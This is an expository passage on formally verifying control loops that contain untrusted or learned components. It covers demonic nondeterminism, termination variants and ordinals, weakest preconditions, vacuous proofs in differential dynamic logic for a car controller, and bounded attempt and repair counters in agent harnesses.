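This shows that a safe action exists, which is useful to know before training, but it doesn't show that the trained network will pick that action.

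Angelic choice becomes realistic when the harness can try several outputs and recognise a good one. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, while all five succeeded on only 15.5%. The 52.9% figure is an empirical counterpart of the angelic reading, and the 15.5% figure is a counterpart of the demonic one. To reach 52.9% in use, the harness would need a reliable test for identifying a correct attempt among the five.

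Definitions of total correctness usually treat nondeterminism as demonic. *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (Bauer, Park and Simpson, 2024) counts a program as totally correct only if every branch terminates without error and meets the postcondition. Its language also has a construct that evaluates several tests in parallel and continues with any one that comes out true, even if another test never finishes. Similarly, a harness that queries two language models and uses whichever reply arrives first needs only one of the models to return, but the proof has to cover both replies.

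### What a demonic proof covers and what it gives up

A run of the loop contains a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and a demonic proof covers every sequence in which each $a_k$ lies in $C(s_k)$. The sequence may come from a random sampler, a network whose supplier replaces the weights overnight, or an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a file. An invariant proof shows that one cycle preserves the invariant for every action in $C(s)$, so it doesn't matter why the component chose an action, what it did earlier or who influenced it. The proof does depend on the action lying in $C(s)$, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can bypass that restriction.

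A drawback of demonic proofs is that they cannot rely on the component being good at its job. Suppose a coding agent may output any command. One permitted run lists the same folder in every cycle, so no demonic proof can show that the agent fixes the bug. Similarly, if a component can make a fatal choice, a demonic proof of safety fails whether the component makes that choice once in a trillion cycles or every time. Making $C(s)$ larger makes the assumption more likely to hold, but fewer claims remain true. The claims one can still prove are mostly those that the rest of the loop enforces, for instance by limiting the component to a control envelope.

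A demonic proof about single runs also doesn't show that two runs agree, because an agent could meet its specification in every run and still write a different patch each time. Alpern and Schneider define properties as sets of single executions, whereas Qin and colleagues define determinism by comparing pairs of executions.

### Loops that always end but have no bound

An agent that first chooses a natural number $n$ and then takes exactly $n$ more steps always stops, because $n$ is finite. But no limit set in advance covers every run, since the agent could always choose a larger number.

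A harness that asks the agent "continue?" after every step can also end after any number of steps, so its finished runs have the same possible lengths as the first loop's. But it has one additional possible run, in which the agent answers "yes" forever. A demonic proof of termination therefore exists for the first loop but not for this one.

The proof for the first loop needs more than a whole-number variant. Suppose the variant has the value $m$ before the agent names its number, and the agent names $m$. There are now $m$ steps left, and the variant has to fall by at least one in each without going below zero, so it must still be at least $m$. It therefore did not fall, as a variant must, in the cycle in which the agent named the number. The same argument applies to any other starting value.

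*Ordinals* solve this by continuing the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is $\omega$. The variant is $\omega$ before the choice and the number of remaining steps after it. Any decrease from $\omega$ leads to a whole number, which can then decrease only finitely many times. More generally, no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. If the agent may name a new number up to $k$ more times, and $n$ steps remain from the current one, the variant is $\omega \cdot k + n$. In practice, one can write this as a pair $(k, n)$ and compare the second entries only when the first are equal.

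Dijkstra (1976), in *A Discipline of Programming*, argued that no real program could make the first kind of choice. His language offers finitely many alternatives at each step, so a loop that always ends must have a bound on its number of steps. Suppose it had no bound. The first step has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them allows arbitrarily long continuations. The same argument applies to the next step from that outcome, and repeating it constructs a run that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that the loop always ends. So a program that can produce every natural number by such steps must also be able to run for ever, as the "continue?" loop can.

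*Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (Apt and Plotkin, 1986) studies a language with a statement that assigns an arbitrary natural number to a variable. It gives proof rules for total correctness that use ordinals, and shows that $\omega$ and its first few successors are not enough. To cover every program in the language, the rules need every ordinal that a computable ordering can represent.

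Dijkstra's objection applies to an actual language model. If the harness caps the length of a reply, there are finitely many replies, so there is a largest number that the agent can name. This bound may be too large to be useful, since a 20-digit number of steps at one step per second can take over three trillion years. Unbounded choice is still useful in abstract models. For example, a model may assume that the component always returns but set no limit on how long it takes. The delay can then be any finite number of clock ticks, so a proof that counts ticks needs an ordinal. If the model adds a deadline, an ordinary integer is enough.

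### Whether fairness is a reasonable assumption

We can make the "continue?" loop end by assuming *fairness*. Under *strong* fairness, an option that is available infinitely often must occur infinitely often. *Weak* fairness requires this only if the option stays available without interruption from some point on. The agent can stop in every round, so weak fairness is enough to rule out the run in which it never stops. Again, the loop always ends, but the number of rounds has no bound.

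Fairness is a natural assumption about a scheduler that shares a processor among several programs, because an engineer can write the scheduler to give each program a turn and then prove that it does. Nobody builds a learned component this way. A deterministic policy always outputs the same action in a given state, so if that action leads back to the same state, the loop repeats forever and never takes the other options. A component whose outputs vary can still be unfair. In Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 runs, the first 102 tokens were identical, although the model's vocabulary contained thousands of alternatives at each position.

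Random sampling better supports the assumption. If the probability of stopping is at least some fixed positive number in every round, the loop ends with probability 1. But that probability may shrink towards zero as the loop runs and the prompt grows. Many samplers also discard all but the most likely tokens, which can make the probability of stopping exactly zero. An attacker who can write into the agent's prompt may be able to cause this.

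Fairness is also a liveness property, so no monitor can detect a violation of it, because an agent that has continued a million times may still stop in the next round. A limit on the number of rounds makes the assumption unnecessary, because the harness can enforce the limit itself.

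## Partial and total correctness, and proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A run of a control loop can miss its goal without reaching a bad state. It may *diverge*, continuing forever, or it may *fail*, for example because the harness crashes. In a mathematical model, a run can also be *blocked*, when the model allows no next step. This can't happen to a real car, which keeps moving whatever the model allows.

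Partial correctness places no requirement on runs that never finish, while total correctness requires every run to finish without failing. Logics differ in how they handle blocked runs. In the logic Selvaraj and colleagues use for automated driving, a blocked run can only make a safety proof easier.

### Weakest preconditions

A *Hoare triple* $\{P\}\,S\,\{R\}$ means that if the program $S$ starts in a state satisfying $P$ and finishes, it ends in a state satisfying $R$. The precondition $P$ only has to be sufficient, and $S$ may run forever. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) instead sought the exact set of states from which $S$ is certain to finish in a state satisfying $R$. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues use a five-part version of the Hoare triple for the simplex architecture, in which a verified fallback controller can take over from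 an untrusted one.

The *weakest precondition* $wp(S, R)$ is true in exactly those states from which every run of $S$ finishes properly in a state satisfying $R$. The *weakest liberal precondition* $wlp(S, R)$ only requires that the runs that do finish end in such a state. The two are related by

$$wp(S, R) = wp(S, \text{true}) \wedge wlp(S, R),$$

where $wp(S, \text{true})$ means that every run finishes. A program is partially correct for $P$ and $R$ if $P$ implies $wlp(S, R)$, and totally correct if $P$ implies $wp(S, R)$.

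Suppose the harness that asks an agent "continue?" after every step also prevents it from writing outside its working directory. If $R$ is "no file outside the directory has changed", $wlp(S, R)$ is true in every starting state where $R$ holds. But $wp(S, R)$ is false in every state, because the agent may always answer "yes", in which case the loop never terminates.

Dijkstra's conditional statement lists several commands, each with a *guard*, a test that must be true before the program may choose that command. If several guards are true, the program may choose any of their commands. If none is true, it aborts. For guards $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ and commands $S_1, \ldots, S_n$,

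$$wp(\text{IF}, R) = (B_1 \vee \ldots \vee B_n) \wedge (B_1 \Rightarrow wp(S_1, R)) \wedge \ldots \wedge (B_n \Rightarrow wp(S_n, R)).$$

Suppose that at 10 m/s the car's controller has only two commands, coasting, which is guarded by "the gap is at least 15 m", and full acceleration, which is guarded by "the gap is at least 17.35 m". When the gap is 11 m, both guards are false, so the first bracket is false and the weakest precondition fails for every $R$, which reveals the missing action.

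This depends on a rule that Dijkstra calls the Law of the Excluded Miracle, $wp(S, \text{false}) = \text{false}$, which means that no program can be guaranteed to end in a state that satisfies an impossible condition. Some later calculi drop the law so that a guard can be a command in its own right, one that has no outcome when the guard is false. If $S$ is such a command and its guard is false, $wp(S, R)$ is true for every $R$, including "false". A proof of total correctness in one of these calculi can therefore succeed because the program has no outcome.

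### Differential dynamic logic

*Differential dynamic logic* describes systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its programs use seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Sets $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Sets $x$ to an arbitrary real number |
| $?P$ | Continues if $P$ is true, and otherwise deletes the run |
| $x' = f(x) \;\&\; Q$ | Follows the differential equation for any length of time during which $Q$ stays true |
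| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha; \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |

If $g$ is the gap, one cycle of the car with an unrestricted component is

$$a := *;\;\; ?(-5 \le a \le 2);\;\; t := 0;\;\; g' = -v,\, v' = a,\, t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0 \wedge t \le 0.5.$$

The first two statements pick an arbitrary number and discard the run if that number is outside the range, so in effect they choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s². This pattern is still standard for control envelopes, which are sets of safe actions from which any controller may choose. For instance, *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) always pairs an arbitrary assignment with a test.

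The meaning of a program $\alpha$ is the set of pairs $(s, s')$ such that some run of $\alpha$ starts in $s$ and ends in $s'$. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) defines the logic's two *modalities* from these pairs. The box formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ is true in $s$ if $\varphi$ is true in every $s'$ paired with $s$, and the diamond formula $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ is true in $s$ if $\varphi$ is true in at least one such $s'$. If no run of $\alpha$ from $s$ finishes, $s$ is not paired with any state, so $[\alpha]\varphi$ is true in $s$ and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ is false, whatever $\varphi$ is.

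According to *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (2019), the Hoare triple $\{P\}\,\alpha\,\{Q\}$ corresponds to $P \to [\alpha]Q$, so the box expresses partial correctness. *RDFdL* (2026) says the box means that every execution "terminates in a state satisfying" $\varphi$. The definition doesn't guarantee termination, although this wording sounds as if it does.

For a choice followed by a test, the definitions reduce to

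$$[a := *;\, ?C(a)]\,\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall a\,(C(a) \to \varphi), \qquad \langle a := *;\, ?C(a)\rangle\,\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists a\,(C(a) \wedge \varphi).$$

If no $a$ satisfies $C$, the formula on the left holds for any $\varphi$. This is a *vacuous* proof, one that succeeds because the model contains no run that could violate the claim.

### Why neither modality is enough

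"Every run finishes and is safe" is a stronger claim than the box and diamond formulas combined. The box formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ doesn't require any run to finish, and the diamond formula $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ requires only one run to finish safely. Suppose the model first chooses whether the road is wet or dry, and the controller has a permitted action only on a dry road. Both formulas hold because the run on a dry road finishes safely and no run on a wet road finishes. Proving them therefore doesn't establish that the controller has an action on a wet road.

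A nested formula does reveal it. If *env* chooses the road and *ctrl* the action, $[\text{env}]\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}$ means that the controller has an action whatever road *env* chooses. Proving both this and a box formula for the whole cycle shows that the controller always has a permitted action and that every permitted action is safe.

Harel and Pratt, in *Nondeterminism in Logics of Programs* (1978), treat infinite runs separately. They add a modality $[\alpha]^+\varphi$, pronounced "box-plus", which is true if no run of $\alpha$ diverges and every final state satisfies $\varphi$. It does not exclude runs that end at a false test. The claims in this section compare as follows:

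| Claim about a starting state | If some run never ends | If some run reaches a false test and has no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $wlp(S, R)$ | Can still hold | Can still hold |
| $wp(S, R)$, as Dijkstra defined it in 1975 | Fails | Fails |
| $wp(S, R)$ without the Law of the Excluded Miracle | Fails | Can still hold |
| $[\alpha]\varphi$ | Can still hold | Can still hold |
| $[\alpha]^+\varphi$ | Fails | Can still hold |
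| $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ | Holds if another run ends well | Holds if another run ends well |

Harel and Pratt object to Dijkstra's operator because it combines a limit on what the program may do with a guarantee about what it must do. They also argue that total correctness is ill-defined for nondeterministic programs until one specifies how to execute them. For example, a false test might end the run, or it might send the program back to try another value. Control software can go back while it is searching for an acceleration, but not after the car has moved.

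Forbidding tests to fail would not work for the choose-and-test pattern, which relies on failed tests to remove unwanted values. It is more useful to check that at least one value passes.

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) gives a separate loop rule for diamond formulas. If $\varphi(n)$ and $n > 0$ imply $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi(n-1)$, then from any state satisfying $\varphi(n)$, some number of repetitions of $\alpha$ leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds for a value of zero or less. If $\varphi(n)$ means "the speed is at most $2.5n$ m/s", the rule proves that the car can stop, because full braking is one of the permitted actions. Dijkstra's loop theorem proves that the loop will stop, because it requires the variant to fall whichever command the program chooses. According to *RDFdL*, KeYmaera X, the main theorem prover for this logic, has good support for safety proofs with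 the box but not for liveness proofs with the diamond.

### The car at 11 metres

Suppose a designer writes the rule for safe accelerations correctly but forgets to allow braking:

$$\text{ctrl} \;=\; a := *;\;\; ?\left(0 \le a \le 2 \;\wedge\; g \ge vT + \frac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}\right).$$

At 10 m/s with a gap of 11 m, even coasting needs 15 m, so no acceleration passes the test. No run from this state completes, so $[\text{ctrl}; \text{plant}]\,\varphi$ is true there for every $\varphi$, including "the gap is 100 m".

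The full safety proof also succeeds, again with the invariant $g \ge v^2/(2b)$. Every action that passes the test preserves the invariant, and where no action passes, there is nothing to check. The prover therefore accepts that the gap never falls below zero, however many cycles the loop runs. Yet the car can easily reach the problematic state. At a gap of 16 m, for example, the model permits coasting, which reduces the gap to 11 m in one cycle.

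The real car's next motion depends on its hardware. If the actuators keep the last acceleration they received, the car continues at 10 m/s. After 0.1 s, it passes the last point where full braking could prevent a collision, and after 1.1 s it hits the obstacle at full speed. Full braking 11 m from the obstacle would have stopped it with 1 m to spare.

A diamond formula about the whole loop does not detect the error. Since $\alpha^*$ may repeat zero times, $\langle(\text{ctrl}; \text{plant})^*\rangle\,(g \ge 0)$ is already true at the start. The check has to apply to each decision:

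$$g \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\wedge\; v \ge 0 \;\to\; \langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}.$$

This is false at 11 m. It becomes true if the designer lets the controller choose any acceleration down to −5 m/s², because full braking is permitted in every state that satisfies the invariant.

One can also turn the missing action into an explicit failure state. The model gets a second branch that runs only if no acceleration passes the test and sets a variable *failed* to 1. If the invariant includes "*failed* is 0", the box formula is now false at 11 m, because the run that was blocked now finishes in a state that violates the invariant. Letting this branch keep the previous acceleration is more realistic still. The car then coasts to a gap of 6 m while still needing 10 m to stop, which violates the invariant. Bauer and colleagues build failure into the logic by giving errors a special value,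 separate from non-termination. Even their partial-correctness triples then forbid errors, though they allow runs that never end.

Game logics offer another solution. Each choice and each test belongs to one of two players, here the controller and its environment, and a player loses if its test fails. At 11 m the controller loses, as it should. But the environment's tests represent the assumptions about it, so the controller can also win by leaving the environment without a permitted move.

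### An environment that moves out of the way

Selvaraj and colleagues found a similar problem in differential dynamic logic. Their model repositions the obstacle in every cycle. No controller could avoid an obstacle placed directly in front of a moving car, so the model only allows positions that are at least the stopping distance away. This restriction seems reasonable, and it lets an obstacle stay where it is as long as the car remains at least that far from it.

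The faulty safety controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle during the next cycle, even under full acceleration, and ignores the distance needed to stop after that. In their example, the car is at rest 1 m from an obstacle, cycles last 1 s, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the braking rate is 3 m/s². The nominal controller requests 1.8 m/s². Full acceleration would cover exactly 1 m in one cycle, so the safety controller accepts the request. One second later, the car is moving at 1.8 m/s with 0.1 m left, but it needs $1.8^2/(2 \cdot 3) = 0.54$ m to stop.

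In the next cycle, leaving the obstacle in place would violate the environment's assumption, so the environment has to move it at least 0.44 m further away. The car never hits anything in the model, and KeYmaera X proves it safe with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle".

To rule this out, the modeller states which moves must always remain possible for the environment. These form a relation $R$ between old and new values. Here $R$ contains every pair in which the obstacle stays put or moves away. For an invariant $\zeta$, with $s$ for the state of the car and $e$ for the obstacle's position, the condition is

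$$\rho \;\equiv\; \forall s\, \forall e\, \forall e_1\, \big(\zeta(s, e) \wedge R(e, e_1) \to \langle\text{env}\rangle(e = e_1)\big).$$

In every state satisfying the invariant, the environment must be able to make any move in $R$. The first theorem combines this condition with the usual proof that one cycle preserves the invariant. For any state satisfying the invariant and any move in $R$, some run of the environment makes that move, by $\rho$. The cycle preserves the invariant in every run, including this one. So the controller has to preserve the invariant whichever move in $R$ the environment makes, and cannot rely on the environment to avoid any of them.

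The false proof no longer works with either invariant. The weak one fails the condition because it allows the state with 0.1 m left, where the obstacle can't stay still. The stronger one, "the gap is at least the stopping distance", meets the condition, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, relate this to the practice of giving every test a default case. If the environment may always do nothing, it can always leave the obstacle in place. They show that adding this option is essentially equivalent to requiring that $R$ contain every pair $(e, e)$. They also note that a runtime monitor for the environment's assumption would react too late, because the controller makes its unsafe choice before the assumption fails.

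### A controller that makes no difference

Assumptions can also be so strong that the safety controller is irrelevant. In another of their models, the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current stopping distance. The environment keeps the obstacle at least that far away, so the car can't reach it within a cycle, whatever the safety controller does.

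The assumption allows dangerous requests. The car from the earlier examples, travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m, covers 5.25 m under full acceleration. That is less than its 10 m stopping distance, so the assumption permits the request. The car then has 4.75 m left but needs 12.1 m to stop.

Proving that at least one safe run exists doesn't expose the problem, since the model has plenty of safe runs. Instead, one can remove the safety controller and test whether the invariant still holds. If it does, the original proof showed nothing about the controller. The proof is informative only if

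$$\exists s\, \exists e\, \exists a\, \big(\zeta \wedge \langle\text{env}; \text{aux}; \text{plant}\rangle\, \neg\zeta\big),$$

where *aux* is the nominal controller. In words, the system without its safety controller must be able to break the invariant. Proving this directly can be difficult in a large model, so the second theorem uses a stronger condition in two parts. There must be a request that breaks a version of the invariant that takes the requested acceleration into account, and the plant must then be able to move to a state that violates the invariant. If the proof fails, the modeller can see which part is responsible.

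Their results for three models are:

| Model | Invariant | Extra conditions | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Car has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes, wrongly |
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Car has not passed the obstacle | $\rho$ | No, the invariant is too weak |
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Gap is at least the stopping distance | $\rho$ | No, the controller breaks the invariant |
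| Controller makes no difference | Car has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes, wrongly |
| Controller makes no difference | Car has not passed the obstacle | Controller must matter | No, the invariant holds without it |
| Corrected | Car has not passed the obstacle | None | Yes |
| Corrected | Car has not passed the obstacle | Both | No, the invariant is too weak |
| Corrected | Gap is at least the stopping distance | Both | Yes |

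The corrected model fails the conditions with the weak invariant even though its controller is sound, so a failed condition may only mean that the modeller needs a stronger invariant. The invariant that works here describes the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the car, which control engineers call the *maximal control invariant set*. Formulas for this set already exist for some simple systems, and Selvaraj and colleagues suggest using them as candidate invariants. They also applied both conditions to an existing model of the European Train Control System, which passed.

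### Errors that the conditions miss

The modeller chooses $R$, and if $R$ is empty, $\rho$ holds trivially. The other condition needs only one state in which the controller matters, so the assumptions may still remove most of the dangerous situations. (Runtime checks in agent software can be vacuous too, if the events they look for never occur.)

A misplaced test in the plant can also go undetected by both conditions. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) describes a controller that uses the three-term distance formula with the requested acceleration. The formula is wrong if the car would stop before the end of the cycle. At 1 m/s, with a request of −4 m/s² and the running example's half-second cycle, it gives 0.1 m, but the car needs 0.125 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 0.11 m away.

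The prover rejects this controller if the plant may run for any time up to $T$. If the modeller adds the test $?(t = T)$ after the plant, so that every cycle lasts exactly $T$, the faulty controller can be proved safe. In the example, the car would come to rest after 0.25 s, and it cannot roll backwards in the model. No run lasts the full half-second, so the test discards the run that contains the collision. The environment is unchanged, so $\rho$ still holds, and full acceleration at high speed still shows that the controller matters.

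The controller at 11 m passes both conditions as well. Neither condition mentions the safety controller, which appears only under a box in the proof that a cycle preserves the invariant. Even a controller that never has a permitted action when it needs to intervene would pass. The controllers in these papers avoid this defect because they always have full braking available, but for other designs one should also prove

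$$\zeta \to [\text{env}; \text{aux}]\,\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\text{true}.$$

This formula still assumes that the nominal controller returns something. In the models above, *aux* picks a number within fixed bounds in every cycle, so they don't cover a learned component that returns nothing. One can add this case with a branch in *aux* that sets a variable *missing* to 1, and have the safety controller brake fully whenever *missing* is 1. Since full braking always preserves the stopping-distance invariant, the safety proof covers any pattern of missing outputs. The model assumes that the loop detects a missing output at the start of the cycle. If the loop waits 0.1 s for a reply while the car coasts at 10 m/s, the car uses up 1 m of its gap, and the proof has to include that distance.

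## Proving termination without trusting the component

A program can force its control loop to end by making every cycle use up something that the component cannot restore. The standard proof rule covers a loop that repeats a body while a condition $B$ is true. Eberhart and colleagues' version uses an invariant $P$ and a variant $e$. The proof must show that whenever $P$ and $B$ hold, the body finishes, preserves $P$ and lowers $e$ by at least 1 without taking it below zero. This guarantees that the loop ends with $P$ true and $B$ false. The minimum step of 1 rules out quantities that can fall for ever, such as a car's speed if it halves in every cycle.

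The simplest variant is the number of attempts left:

$$k := 0;\;\; \text{while}\,(k < m \wedge \neg\textit{done})\;\{\,k := k + 1;\;\; \textit{attempt}\,\}$$

Here *attempt* gets an action from the component, applies it and sets *done* if the job is finished. The variant $m - k$ falls by one in every cycle, whatever action the component returns.

The proof still needs two facts. First, only the first statement of the body may change $k$, so an agent that runs shell commands must not be able to reach where the harness stores it. Second, each attempt must finish, because the rule requires the loop's body to terminate. The counter therefore reduces proving that the loop terminates to proving that each call does.

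Continuous motion has no separate steps, so the rule needs a minimum rate of decrease instead. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds a *terminator*, a negative quantity that cannot rise, and requires the variant's rate of change to stay at or below it. For example, the car from the earlier examples might accelerate fully for one half-second cycle and then brake fully. During acceleration, the variant is the time left in the cycle, with terminator −1. During braking, it is the speed, with terminator −5. The car stops after 0.5 s of acceleration and 11/5 = 2.2 s of braking, a total of 2.7 s.

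### The five parts of a Hoare quintuple

Eberhart and colleagues write their specifications as *Hoare quintuples*,

$$A : [P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : G.$$

$P$, $\alpha$ and $Q$ are the precondition, program and postcondition of an ordinary Hoare triple. $A$ is an assumption about the environment during the run, and $G$ is a guarantee that must hold during the run. For a car that follows another, $P$ may require a safe distance at the start, $Q$ may be "the car has stopped", $A$ may limit how hard the car in front brakes, and $G$ may be "the cars have not collided".

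The definition of total correctness refers to *traces*. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of segments, each with a duration and a record of how every variable changed during it. An assignment takes a segment of zero duration. The quintuple is totally correct if every trace of $\alpha$ that starts in a state satisfying $P$ meets three conditions:

- If $A$ holds throughout, the trace is finite or *incomplete*.
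- If the trace is finite, it ends in a state satisfying $Q$.
- $G$ holds at least as long as $A$ has held without interruption.

*Formal Verification of Automated Driving* explains the whole claim as conditional on $A$, but the second condition, as printed, applies even when $A$ fails.

Incomplete traces are a technicality of continuous time. During a three-second braking phase, the car in front may change its acceleration after 1 s, again after another ½ s, then after ¼ s, and so on. This trace has infinitely many segments but covers only 2 s. It does not show that braking goes on forever, because a longer trace matches it for those 2 s and then continues, so the definition does not count it as a failure to terminate.

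### Switching for ever between two controllers

In the simplex architecture, a main controller $\alpha$ runs while a condition $C$ is true, and a verified fallback $\beta$ takes over when $C$ fails. If the fallback never gives control back, control switches at most once. Eberhart and colleagues also want the main controller to resume once the danger has passed. In one of their simulations, the fallback brakes because another car slows down, and the main controller then resumes its manoeuvre and takes the car to its stopping place on the shoulder.

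Two controllers that can each hand over to the other may keep switching forever. For example, the main controller might repeatedly drive too close to the car in front, and the fallback might repeatedly restore the gap. The car would stay safe throughout but never pull over.

Let $C'$ be the condition under which the fallback keeps control. The first remedy adds a counter $c$, which goes up by one whenever the fallback starts, and replaces $C'$ by

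$$c \le N \;\Rightarrow\; C'.$$

Once $c$ exceeds $N$, this condition is true whatever happens to $C'$, so the fallback runs to its end. With $N = 2$, the main controller can get control back at most twice.

The second remedy uses a clock $t$ and records the time $t_0$ at which the fallback last started. The new condition is

$$(t - t_0 \ge \varepsilon \wedge t \le T) \;\Rightarrow\; C'.$$

The fallback can now return control to the main controller only after running for at least $\varepsilon$, and no later than time $T$. If $T$ is 60 s and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 s, there can be at most 120 returns. Without $\varepsilon$, control might switch between the two infinitely often in a finite time.

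Both remedies reduce performance somewhat, because after the last permitted return the car can't resume the main controller's plan even if the road is clear. They also leave $C$ unchanged, so if the main controller has control at time $T$ and keeps $C$ true, it can run indefinitely. The proofs rule this out by assuming that neither controller runs for ever by itself.

### What the lemma about a black box assumes

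This assumption also appears in a lemma intended for a main controller whose behaviour is unknown. One of the lemma's premises is

$$A : [\text{true}]\;\alpha\;[\text{true}] : \text{true}.$$

Every state satisfies "true", so the premise's conditions on the final state and on safety hold for any program. The termination condition still requires $\alpha$ to finish from every starting state as long as the environment satisfies $A$. The premise thus excludes a cruise controller that runs for as long as it is switched on, as well as a planner that hangs.

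Partial correctness drops the termination condition, so the premise is true of every program and the lemma covers a black box. Eberhart and colleagues use the lemma this way in their main example, where they claim only partial correctness for an unknown controller combined with two fallbacks.

One could try to remove the assumption by adding a time limit to $C$, so that the main controller loses control when the clock reaches $T$. Whether this works depends on how the model interrupts a program. The construct "$\alpha$ as long as $C$" rewrites $\alpha$ to test $C$ before each assignment and on each pass through a loop, and to stop continuous motion as soon as $C$ fails. The time limit does stop a controller that would otherwise drive forever, because the clock advances while the car moves.

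It does not stop a computation that hangs. In these definitions, the clock, the car and its surroundings change only during continuous motion, and assignments take no time. Suppose the controller adds 1 to a variable in an endless loop. The rewritten program tests $C$ on every pass, but the clock and the gap haven't changed, so $C$ stays true. The loop stops only if its own assignments make $C$ false.

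The partial-correctness proof accepts this run, because a car that never moves again in the model hits nothing. A real car would keep moving.

A better model lets time pass while the loop waits. Let $r$ be a variable that the environment sets to 1 when a reply arrives. A car that coasts for up to $D$ seconds while it waits is then

$$t_0 := t;\;\; \text{dwhile}\,(r < 1 \wedge t - t_0 < D)\;\{g' = -v,\; t' = 1\},$$

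where *dwhile* follows the equations for as long as its condition is true. The time left, $D - (t - t_0)$, falls at rate 1, so the wait ends whether or not a reply arrives. The component is no longer a program inside the model, so the proof needs no assumption that it finishes. Instead, it assumes that the real system has a timer that works like this one.

### Attempts and repairs in agent loops

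Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the attempt counter to software agents in an unreviewed preprint about their own harness. In each attempt, a worker (usually an agent) changes some files. A *gate*, which is a checking program that the worker cannot modify, then accepts or rejects the result. They prove that this loop ends within $m$ attempts, provided every call to the worker and the gate returns.

A second rule stops the loop after $w$ consecutive attempts without progress. If the last useful attempt was number $j$, the run takes at most $\min(m, w + j)$ attempts. With $m = 10$ and $w = 3$, the loop stops after the fifth attempt if the worker gets stuck after the second. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 tests, but these used a scripted worker, so they check the harness's arithmetic and not how agents behave.

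Larger jobs have several steps, some of which depend on others. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), the source of Wei's count of agent projects, arranges these steps in a fixed graph without cycles. Each step has a limited number of retries and never runs again once finished, so the total number of retries is at most the sum of the steps' limits. A graph without such limits may not terminate. In the paper's informal survey, three of four graph-based projects had unbounded recovery loops, compared with none of seven based on state machines, though the paper describes this classification as subjective.

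When a step fails because of a mistake in an earlier one, such as tests failing because the design was wrong, the harness should rerun the earlier step and everything that depends on it. Wei's framework rules this out, but Bhardwaj and colleagues allow it and call it a *repair*. A repair gives the repeated steps a fresh set of attempts, so the number of attempts left goes up and no longer works as a variant.

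Their solution is to limit the whole run to $R$ repairs and to use a pair as the variant, the repairs left and then the attempts left. As with the pairs used earlier for unbounded choices, the second entry may rise whenever the first falls. If step $i$ may take $m_i$ attempts, the total is at most

$$(R + 1) \sum_i m_i.$$

For three steps with three attempts each and $R = 2$, this is 3 × 9 = 27. The worst case goes as follows:

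| Event | Attempts used | Repairs left | Attempts left | 10 × repairs left + attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 9 | 29 |
| The last step fails | 9 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| First repair | 9 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| The last step fails again | 18 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Second repair | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The last step uses its final attempt | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column falls by exactly one with every attempt and every repair, so a whole number could replace the pair here. This is possible because a repair restores at most nine attempts. Adding the repairs and attempts left without weights would not work, because that sum rises from 2 to 10 at the first repair.

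The bound is often too high. If a failure in the third step only sends the work back to the second, each repair repeats two steps, and the maximum is 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because an operator can work it out from the configuration file before the run. They cite theoretical results showing that an algorithm can decide whether a workflow with resets always stops, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't include how many calls the operator would have to pay for.

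They require a single repair budget for the whole run because, they argue, two steps with separate budgets could repair each other for ever. This happens only if a repair also restores the steps' repair budgets. Suppose the build step and the test step may each send work back to the design step once, and each repair restores the other step's budget. The two steps can then fail in turn for ever. Separate budgets that nothing restores would also guarantee termination, with their sum in place of $R$.

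The count must also survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness reads the number of repairs from a log on disk, outside the agent's workspace. When they kept the number in memory instead, a restart reset it and their test never finished. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which describes an agent that fixes programs for AI accelerators, also keeps its counts in a persistent log. The agent is limited to 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task and 5 rounds of repair, regardless of what it reports. These limits stayed in place in every experiment because the loop would not terminate without them.

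### Variants that measure progress

A variant can also measure how much work remains. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) repairs database queries written by a language model, and its variant is the number of rules that the current query violates. The harness accepts a new query only if this number falls, and it allows at most $k_{\max}$ proposals for each accepted query. If the original query has 4 violations and $k_{\max} = 3$, the loop makes at most 12 model calls. This bound holds however the model behaves, because the harness enforces the decrease.

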